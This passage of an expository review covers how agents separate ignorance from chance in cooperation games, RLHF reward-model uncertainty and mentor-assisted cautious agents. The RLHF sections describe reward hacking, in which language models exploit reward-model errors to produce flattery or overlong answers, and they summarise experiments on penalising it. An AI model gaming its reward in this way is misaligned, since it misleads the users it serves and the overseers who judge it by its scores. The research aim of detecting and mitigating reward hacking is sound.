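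The spiral cannot start against a partner with a fixed rule, such as Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move. In the main experiment, the separating agent did better than the other agent against Tit-for-Tat until the slip rate reached 25%, when they did equally well. The advantage seems to be small, since the agents' scores in the tuning runs never differed by more than 0.04 points per round.

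Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Once any slips occurred, both agents learned to exploit this strategy by defecting, which earned them 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, the same average as mutual cooperation. The separating agent took longer to start exploiting it and scored slightly less.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating. Only the separating agent knew the true slip rate, and Mahadew and Shock report that a merging agent whose starting assumptions allow for noise recovers much of the advantage. How often the agents revised their model of the partner also mattered more than the separation. With 5% slips and plans three rounds long, both agents cooperated in only 17% of rounds when they revised it every five rounds. When they revised it every 50 rounds, the merging agent cooperated in 64% of rounds and the separating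 agent in 82%.

Separating ignorance from randomness also helped little when the agent had no reason to explore. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information from both agents, neither cooperated with Tit-for-Tat in more than 20% of rounds. With the value of information included, the separating agent had cooperated in 70% of rounds at a 10% slip rate.

### Why merging costs less in the stag hunt

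Mahadew and Shock repeated the comparison in the stag hunt, and the difference largely disappeared. When each agent played a copy of itself, the separating agent did slightly better at slip rates of 5% and 10%, but within the margin of error. Against Tit-for-Tat, the merging agent did slightly better when slips were rare. Neither agent collapsed suddenly. Their explanation is that nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner in this game, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

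The payoffs may be a further reason. In a single round of the stag hunt, the player needs to know only how likely the partner is to hunt stag, and should hunt stag too if that probability is above one half. A merging agent can estimate this from the moves it sees, without knowing why some hunts fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating benefits the player only through its effect on the partner's later moves. The player therefore has to learn how the partner responds, and slips by either player make this harder. The tuning runs against Tit-for-Tat fit this explanation, because agents that looked only one round ahead almost never cooperated when slips were rare, whether or not they separated the two sources.

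### Risk aversion and the stag

Merging is more harmful in the stag hunt when the agent also penalizes uncertainty. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) study a version in which two players who both hunt stag get 5 each, a player who hunts hare always gets 2, and a player who hunts stag alone loses 5. A player who cares only about the average payoff should hunt stag if the partner does so more than 70% of the time. Ganguly and colleagues show that risk aversion raises this threshold, because only the payoff from hunting stag varies.

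For example, if the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag has an average payoff of 3 with a standard deviation of 4. An agent that subtracts half the standard deviation scores it at 1 and hunts hare. With this penalty, the agent would hunt stag only if the partner did so at least about 87% of the time.

As with actions A and B, the agent applies the same penalty to a familiar partner who fails one time in five and to a stranger with an 80% chance of being completely reliable. Over ten rounds with the stranger, trying the stag once and switching to hare if the partner doesn't join in would score 35.2 after the agent subtracts half the standard deviation of the total, compared with 20 for hunting hare throughout.

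Ganguly and colleagues propose an algorithm that leaves the payoffs alone and changes how much the agent learns from each hunt. The agent keeps a running estimate p of how often the partner hunts stag. Whenever the agent itself hunts stag, it multiplies the resulting change to its policy by a trust factor:

Trust factor = 1 / (1 + β × p(1 − p))

If p is one half, the agent learns 80% as much as normal from a stag hunt when β is 1, and 133% as much when β is −1. In both cases, it learns the normal amount from hunting hare. A positive β is meant to stop the agent from giving up on stag after a few failures caused by noise in the partner's behavior.

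In the main experiment, added noise in the partner's strategy made its moves random. The agent labeled risk-averse (β = −1) hunted stag about 10% of the time, compared with more than 92% for the agent labeled risk-seeking (β = 1) and about 75% for an ordinary learning algorithm.

The results match the argument that risk aversion undermines cooperation, but they are weak evidence for it. The paper uses its labels inconsistently, and elsewhere a positive β is the risk-averse setting. In a separate test with 40% partner noise, agents with a β of 1 or 2 ended up cooperating only about half the time, while an agent with a β of −1 stayed above 90%. The same setting seems to have opposite effects on cooperation in the two experiments.

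The comparison also can't show the harm from merging ignorance with chance, because none of the agents separates the two. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much the partner's moves vary, and it does not shrink as the agent gets to know the partner. A random partner also has no hidden intentions to discover. If the random draws favored neither action, the partner hunted stag about half the time, which is below the 70% threshold, so hunting hare would have been the right choice.

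Learning agents can come to favor hare, the safe choice in a Stag Hunt, without any added risk aversion. According to *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), agents that learn independently settle on hare when the payoff for hunting stag alone is low enough. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most risk-sensitive multi-agent methods put safety ahead of cooperation, and proposes a controlled form of risk-seeking instead.

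### Doubting one's own estimate of the partner

An agent can perfectly separate ignorance from randomness and still refuse to cooperate if it is averse to ambiguity. Uncertainty about a stranger can support cooperation, because the stranger may turn out to be generous. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, argues that ambiguity aversion can undo this effect. In the model, two players who care somewhat about each other's payoff play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player estimates how altruistic the partner is, and a player with little confidence in that estimate shifts probability towards less altruistic partners.

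In Hashidate's example, the player estimates a 64% chance that the partner is altruistic enough to support cooperation. The player acts as if the chance were 57% at a confidence level of 20, 36% at 5, and 1% at 1. Cooperation requires at least 50%, so it fails when confidence is below about 10.3, even though the 64% estimate is correct.

These numbers rest on what Hashidate describes as an approximation, and the paper's exact rule implies the opposite for the same payoffs: pessimism about the partner would make cooperation easier. Mutual cooperation pays 5 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating with a defector raises the partner's payoff by 9 and lowers the player's own by only 1, so a player who expects defection will cooperate if it values the partner's payoff at 11% of its own. A player who expects cooperation has to value it at 100%.

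The conclusion does hold when the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. In another of Hashidate's payoff sets, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −2. A player who values the partner's payoff half as much as its own should cooperate if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. The player therefore cooperates if it estimates that probability at 75%, but defects if it considers anything from 60% to 90% possible and assumes the worst.

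Experiments with people suggest the same. Vives and FeldmanHall (2018), in *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, measured how willing people were to gamble on known and unknown odds before they played cooperative games. People who tolerated unknown odds cooperated more, in a group game with 103 participants and in a prisoner's dilemma with 60. Tolerance for known odds did not predict cooperation.

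When participants in the prisoner's dilemma could first look through a partner's past choices, their tolerance for unknown odds no longer predicted cooperation either. These are correlations, and the sample was too small to rule out a remaining effect. Still, the results suggest that people treat a stranger's behavior as unknown rather than as a lottery with known odds.

### When caution protects

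Tolerating ignorance about a partner also has drawbacks. In a trust game with 37 participants, Vives and FeldmanHall found that people who tolerated unknown odds entrusted more money to partners who rarely returned any, but no more to trustworthy ones.

Caution can also make an agent less dependent on a particular partner. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt on a small grid. The most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20 as a team, while the least risk-averse hunted stag and earned about 60. When one partner began to act erratically, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But a stag-hunting team would have to lose about two thirds of its return to do worse than the hare hunters did with a reliable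 partner.

The benefit was clearer in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Moderate risk aversion reduced returns only slightly when both partners behaved as they had in training. When the partner acted erratically 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less risk-averse agents kept under 40%. Gonzales and colleagues argue that an agent should treat risk from its partner separately from risk in the environment, because partners change their strategies. This division differs from the one between ignorance and chance, because partner risk includes both a partner's slips and its unknown intentions.

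An agent that excuses slips too readily can be exploited. Suppose the player from the first example cooperates whenever it thinks the partner is probably cooperative. A partner could cooperate twice, defect on purpose, and repeat the pattern indefinitely. Each defection divides the odds that the partner is cooperative by nine, but the two cooperative moves before it multiply them by 81, so the player's belief never falls below 0.97 after a defection. If we ignore accidental slips, the partner averages 3.7 per round and the player only 2.

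The player makes this mistake because it considers only two kinds of partner. Suppose it also considered a partner who intends to defect one time in three. Each run of two cooperative moves and a defection is about 1.8 times as likely from that partner as from a cooperative one who slips. After twelve rounds, the odds in favor of the exploiter would be about eleven times their starting value.

Asking the partner to explain helps only if the answers are mostly honest. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could announce their intended moves in a noisy repeated game. Most messages were true, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating paid well and reduced it when cooperating paid less.

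An agent can also adjust its trust gradually. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, the agent uses its partners' noisy behavior to infer what they value. It then weights each partner's payoff in proportion to how strongly it believes that partner is cooperating in the same way.

An agent can also limit how much it risks losing to an unknown partner. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) reports that adversaries can exploit standard learning agents that have learned to cooperate in the stag hunt. The paper's agent has a budget for the losses it may risk by cooperating. With no initial budget, it was safe from adversaries but rarely cooperated with a copy of itself. A small initial budget led to better joint outcomes with every partner except the adversary, against which the agent did only marginally worse over 100 rounds.

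## Reward-model uncertainty in the training of language models

Developers of language models get much of their evidence about what people value from which of two answers people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

### How errors in the reward model become incentives

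*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual way to fit a reward model. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the next stage, the language model learns to maximize

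Average reward − β × distance from the original model

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 1 and the reward model overrates an answer by 3 points, that answer becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. Researchers call the exploitation of such errors reward hacking. Typical results are flattery and needlessly long answers.

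Much as in offline reinforcement learning, designers lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make the same errors.

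Identically trained reward models can score the same answer quite differently. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten such models on a scale from 1 to 20. For answers that people had accepted, the median variance between the models ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Part of this variance does not matter, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change which answer it predicts people will choose. The models differed less on the gap between the accepted and rejected answers' scores, which had an average variance of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. A penalty on the variance of the raw scores would therefore include disagreement that does not affect which answer ranks higher.

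### Two answers with the same spread

Suppose annotators, the people who judge answers for training, score each answer from 1 to 10. One answer takes a side on a contested question, and half the annotators would give it 9 and the other half 3. Ten reward models all predict this split correctly. A second answer is in a strange format absent from the training data. Annotators would agree about it, but five reward models predict a score of 9 and the other five predict 3. A third, ordinary answer gets 5 from everyone.

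| | Contested answer | Strange format | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Variance between annotators | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance between reward models | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean minus a sixth of the total variance | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Mean minus a sixth of the variance between reward models | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |

A total-uncertainty penalty steers the language model away from both the strangely formatted answer and the contested one, but only the strange format lets it exploit the reward models' errors. As with unfamiliar actions in offline learning, the variant with the highest estimate is often overrated. If training tries 100 strange formats that are all really worth 6, and each reward model scores each format 9 or 3 at random, the highest average score will be about 8.2, which beats an answer reliably worth 8. If the language model instead rewords the contested answer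 100 times without changing how people judge it, the average stays at 6.

Penalizing disagreement between the reward models reduces the gain from this exploitation but does not rule it out. If nine of the ten models give a format a 9, the variance is only 3.2, so the penalty is smallest for the most overrated formats. Collecting human scores for the strange formats would correct the error, whereas collecting more scores for the contested answer would leave its variance at 9.

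### Why annotators disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement due to mistakes or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement due to people's beliefs and experiences. Signal is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. They disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Other disagreements concerned ambiguous requests or whether the model should have refused to answer.

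*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot not to mention the grant, which hurts the students who need it.

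Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 20 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to the rest. The average is 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of students choose the answer without it, so a standard reward model scores that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count, which does not account for how much each person gains or loses.

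Penalizing variation between users would not help the low-income students. Subtracting half the standard deviation of 8.4 reduces the value of mentioning the grant to −1. Without the user's income as an input, a reward model cannot distinguish this variation from chance, and more anonymous votes would not reduce it. If the chatbot asks about income, the variation disappears, and the chatbot can mention the grant only to those who benefit, for an average value of 4.

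### When to avoid a contested answer

Sometimes the disagreement is a good reason for caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers. Half of the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward models did not receive a label showing which criterion was used. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts.

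They also trained a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they ranked answers by the average of this range, the model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts. When they used a score near the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and the model was just as accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts. This score was low for answers that were good by one standard and bad by the other. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

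Avoiding contested answers makes sense here because a harmful answer can do much more damage than an unnecessary refusal. In the Pell Grant example, though, the large effect is a benefit. An answer worth −20 to a fifth of people and 1 to the rest has the same variance as one worth 20 to a fifth and −1 to the rest, so a designer who wants to prevent serious harm needs a measure such as CVaR rather than variance. Even then, comparisons alone may not provide enough information, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from them can always recover each answer's average value.

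### One formula for a pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that covers all three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. They start from a distribution p over the possible rewards for an answer and imagine an adversary who replaces it with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost for departing from p, so the effective reward is

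minimum over Q of: E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p)

At the minimum, r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) must have the same value for every possible reward r. The adversary therefore chooses Q(r) proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives

Effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

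Effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the average minus a multiple of the variance. As β grows, the adversary loses influence and the effective reward approaches the average. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β that limits how far the language model may move from its original behavior, so that designers don't have to tune the penalty separately.

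With β at 3, the normal formula subtracts a sixth of the variance and gives the 4.5 in the table. The exact formula gives 4.7, because the scores of 9 and 3 do not follow a normal distribution. With β at 1, the normal formula gives 1.5, which is below the lowest score any model predicted, while the exact formula gives 3.7. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because these provide too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

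The formula does not separate ignorance from disagreement between people, so it gives the contested answer and the strange format the same score if p includes both. Hahami and colleagues say the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. But they also offer the formula for any distributional reward model, and some of these predict the spread of human judgments. A designer could separate the two sources by averaging over annotators within each reward model before applying the formula, just as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis averaged over chance in the driving example. The contested answer would then score 6 and the strange format 4.7.

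Merging ignorance with randomness is less harmful here than in 1R2R, where heavy noise almost hid the penalty for ignorance. Variances from independent sources add, so under the normal formula a variance of 9 from ignorance adds 1.5 points to the penalty however much the annotators disagree. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show whether the suggested penalty prevents reward hacking.

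### Which estimators measure which source

Whether a penalty targets ignorance depends on where its variance comes from. *RewardUQ* groups the common estimators roughly as follows:

| Estimator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between several reward models, or between several small networks added to one language model | Ignorance |
| Spread of predictions under dropout | Ignorance |
| Range of plausible weights for the final layer (Bayesian) | Ignorance |
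| Variance that a single reward model predicts for its own score | Variation in human judgments |
| Gap between the scores of two answers | How close the choice is, but not how reliable the scores are |

The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) classifies the predicted variance and the Bayesian estimate in the same way. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses both the predicted variance and the disagreement between models.

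These labels depend on assumptions about how people choose. In the standard model, each answer has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in the choice, so any uncertainty about the reward is ignorance. This model cannot represent a divided population. If half of the annotators prefer each answer, it gives both answers the same score, whether people are nearly indifferent or feel strongly in opposite directions.

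Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. They measured how well the gap between two answers' rewards identified the pairs that annotators disagreed on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gap scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets. The variance from a reward model that predicts both a mean and a variance did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and that model predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as the standard ones. The predicted variance therefore contains some information about disagreement, but misses much of it.

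*RewardUQ* compares four estimators of ignorance: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. The researchers scored them by rewarding confident correct predictions and penalizing confident mistakes. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that left the underlying language model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained to judge answers. The comparison did not include training a language model on rewards reduced for uncertainty, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean less reward hacking.

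### Measuring both sources and adding them

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, estimates the two sources separately and then combines them. Five estimates of an action's long-run value provide a measure of ignorance, and three simulated annotators provide a measure of human disagreement. The agent chooses the action with the highest score:

Score = average value / (1 + λ × (a × disagreement between estimates + b × disagreement between annotators))

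Both disagreements are standard deviations. The experiments set λ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. In the earlier example, this formula would give the contested answer and the strange format the same score of 6/(1 + 3), or 1.5. The agent has the information to treat them differently but does not use it when the weights are equal.

The main tests are small grids in which the agent should walk to a goal worth 10 points. Entering a trap square adds 4 points to the reward the agent receives, but the true objective penalizes it. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard learning algorithm entered traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent entered them 274 times. The paper presents this as its main result, a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking.

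However, Singha's agent did not always complete its task. It averaged 1.23 points per episode, while an agent that always reached the goal would average at least 2, because each episode lasts at most 80 steps and the agent loses 0.1 points per step.

On a 6-by-6 grid with one trap, Singha also removed parts of the method:

| What the agent uses | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 16.2 |
| Both sources measured, but no discount | 13.5 |
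| Discount for disagreement between annotators | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement between value estimates | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Both sources contributed, which supports penalizing annotator disagreement as well as ignorance. The value estimates can all agree on a wrong answer, while disagreement between annotators persists and can indicate that some of them have been fooled. But Singha designed the annotators to disagree at the traps. One gave scores close to the true cost, one found the traps moderately appealing, and one scored them at random. Real annotators might disagree most about harmless matters of taste, as in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, and penalizing their disagreement would then discourage good answers.

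Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to their exploiting flaws in the simulator. The discounted agent stayed near 110, about the return of a reference robot trained to avoid jerky movements, though this does not prove that the two walked in a similar way. None of the tests involved a language model or real human feedback.

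### When early caution is followed by reward hacking

Designers can also be cautious before they use a reward model, by training the language model on recorded choices while keeping it close to its original behavior. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pessimism's Paradox* whether this protects against later reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model at three levels of conservatism, then optimized each version against the average score of three smaller reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on school math problems.

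Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods when the reward models' score grew more, relative to its starting value, than accuracy did. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the intermediate one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They propose that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, so that the answers fall into areas where the reward models have little data. The reward models then disagree more, and further training exploits their errors.

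Only part of this explanation matches their measurements. Disagreement between the reward models did increase with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the model's word choices was nearly the same in all three versions, and the more conservative versions gave answers closer to the reward models' training data, not farther from it. The paper's mathematical argument is also inconsistent, because its detailed proof implies that stronger conservatism makes answers more varied.

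The result is tentative. Three values would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The level of conservatism also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure of damage excludes periods when accuracy grew faster than the reward models' score, and the least conservative version had by far the largest of these.

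The second stage did not penalize disagreement between the reward models, so the experiment is not evidence against an ignorance penalty at that stage. It does suggest that staying close to familiar answers may not be an adequate substitute for that penalty. The reward models disagreed most about the answers closest to their training data, so distance from the data was a poor guide to where they were unreliable.

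## Agents that ask for help, slow down or hand over when they lack knowledge

A penalty on ignorance steers an agent away from what it does not know, so the agent seldom learns more about it. Other designs allow the agent to keep learning. It can ask someone who knows, move slowly enough that a mistake does little harm, or let a backup controller act for a while.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

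Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that can leave any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that the designers trust. The agent starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, and a prior probability for each. A world model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent has a similar list of models of the mentor's behavior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

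1. It updates the probabilities of all its models by Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable world models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β, which might be 95%.
3. It computes the expected discounted reward of each plan under each of these models. The lowest figure is the plan's pessimistic value, and the agent selects the plan with the highest one.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the reward that this mentor would expect in this world.
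5. It adds a random positive margin to the pessimistic value of its own plan. If the mentor's value is still higher, or if the agent's own pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

Like a robust planner, the agent averages over outcomes within each model and takes the worst case only across models, so it is pessimistic about ignorance but neutral about randomness.

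### Two models and one mentor

Actions A and B can illustrate the procedure if their rewards lie between 0 and 1. A now gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.9, decided by a fair coin flip each time. B always gives the same reward, either 0.1 or 0.9, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The safe action gives 0.4. With β at 95%, the agent keeps both models of B. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the values below are averages per step.

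| Plan | If B pays 0.9 | If B pays 0.1 | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action every time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B every time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B once, then A if B paid 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

The agent plans to take A and rejects even a single trial of B, because it considers only the worst case. The trial would lose 0.004 if B is bad and gain 0.4 if B is good. Unlike a planner that weighs what it might learn, this agent would never try B on its own.

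Suppose the agent knows that the mentor always chooses B. Half the time it draws the model in which B yields 0.9, and the mentor's value is then 0.4 higher than its own. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, it is below 0.4 a fifth of the time, so on average the agent asks at one step in ten. The mentor then takes B, and the result rules out one of the models. From then on the agent takes B itself if B yielded 0.9 and stays with A if B yielded 0.1, and in both cases it has no further reason to ask.

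If the mentor always chose A, the agent would never ask for help, because the mentor's expected reward would equal the agent's. The coin's randomness gives the agent no reason to ask.

### What the guarantees cover

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1, in the limit the agent's own policy has at least as much value as the mentor's and the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes.

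The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent provably takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, no matter how pessimistic it is.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. It requires a list containing every world model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. A program must also be able to recognize the event within similar limits, although the designers need not know how to describe it. Cohen and Hutter then imagine a doctored copy of the true world, identical until the event occurs and with zero reward forever after. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

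1 − (1 − β) / (prior probability of the doctored copy)

No observation made before the event can distinguish the copy from the truth, so the copy never loses probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent keeps. Then any plan that would cause the event at once has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or asks. The required β can be very close to 100%. If the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%.

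The guarantee applies to useful events as well as harmful ones, so the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to do something helpful. It also covers only events that the history and the chosen action fully determine, such as turning onto a road that nobody has taken, and not a crash that follows by bad luck. After such a crash, every action has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent calls the mentor, which satisfies the theorem but is too late to prevent the crash. To rule out risky actions, a designer would have to apply the theorem to a different event, such as the first action with more than a 1% chance of a crash.

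### From an ideal agent to a practical one

Nobody can run this agent as written. Its list of models may be infinite, and even Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible future up to a planning horizon. With two actions, ten observations and two rewards, there are 40 possibilities at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so the number of futures has more than 700 digits.

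Later work replaces the list of models with a measure of similarity between situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones, so the agent can ask when a situation is far from those it has asked about. The paper shows that with this assumption alone, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the paper's algorithm has an extra risk of catastrophe and a rate of questions that both go to zero.

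*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. Guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's compare the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has already ruined everything passes that test, because the mentor could do no better from there. Their own guarantee compares the two from the same initial state, but it may take a very long time to have any effect. Halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about four million times as many if ten numbers do.

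### Learning that asking is the cautious choice

These agents have a built-in rule for asking. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, instead made asking for help an ordinary action and tested whether an agent would learn when to use it. The agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching label. An eleventh action, asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training only on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing, for which no label is right.

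Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards. Their most cautious method repeatedly draws 20 of the networks and improves the policy under the one that gives it the lowest value. The networks' predictions differ on which label suits a boot, but they all predict a reward of 0.25 for the eleventh action, asking for help. The resulting policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images, 68% of letters and 2% of new digits. A policy based on a single network asked on about 2% of clothing images.

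The 89% figure is for when the method planned for each image separately. When it planned for all the clothing images at once, it asked about only 29% of them, because a network that is pessimistic about one image may be optimistic about another, and these differences partly cancel.

The agent also had to know enough to be cautious. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits, even the most cautious method did not ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help, the eleventh action, gives a reliable reward. With 10% of the digits, the policy asked for help more often than it did with all of them.

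In another test, asking for help brought a small reward if a signal showed that help was available and a large penalty otherwise. Without the signal, the cautious policies never asked and instead chose labels with smaller penalties for mistakes.

In these tasks the digit determines the reward, so the results don't show how the agent handles chance. By the method's logic, every well-trained network would predict an average reward of 0.5 for a coin flip between 0 and 1, and the agent would prefer the flip to asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards.

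### Driving slowly where the model is uncertain

Sometimes no mentor is available, but the agent can make its own mistakes cheap. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a small drone and a model car to avoid obstacles using camera images. An ensemble of neural networks predicts whether a sequence of movements will end in a collision. The robot minimizes the cost of its task plus

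c × speed² × L(average output + λ × standard deviation of the outputs)

where L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The standard deviation measures disagreement between the networks, including variation from dropout, so λ sets the penalty for ignorance.

Suppose the drone's target speed is 1.6 meters per second and it loses one point for each meter per second below that. Let c be 2 and λ be 1. An average output of −2 means a 12% chance of collision, and the drone flies at full speed. If the outputs also have a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted probability is 50%, and the best speed falls to 0.5 meters per second. A collision at that speed has about a tenth of the energy of one at full speed. The drone still flies through the unfamiliar area, so it collects the data that will let it speed up.

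Chance affects the drone's speed only through the average of the networks' predictions. If a door swings into the drone's path half the time, well-trained networks will all predict a 50% risk. The drone flies slowly there too, and more data will not change that.

In simulation, drones without the ignorance penalty reached their target speed but collided at high speed during training. The penalty made these collisions slower, but a large λ also kept the final speed down. To test whether any added caution would work as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Small constants reduced performance without making training safer, and a large one made the drone safer but much too slow. This supports their claim that the uncertainty estimate carries information about the surroundings.

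The real drone also crashed less with the penalty, especially at high speed, but did not fully reach its target speed. With the penalty, the model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second and performed its task about as well, though each version was trained only twice. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot whose uncertainty estimates are too high would be "perpetually scared".

### Handing over to a recovery policy

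A robot arm that presses too hard on a connector may need to back away rather than slow down. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) checks every action that a learning robot proposes. A neural network, the safety critic, predicts the risk that the action will lead to a violation, such as excessive force, and estimates its own epistemic uncertainty. If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. People taught this policy by remotely steering the robot away from near-failures, 200 times for the USB insertion task.

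The table shows the success rate of the final policy and the average number of unsafe events during training.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Remove a block from a stack | Fit a nut onto a peg | Insert a USB connector |
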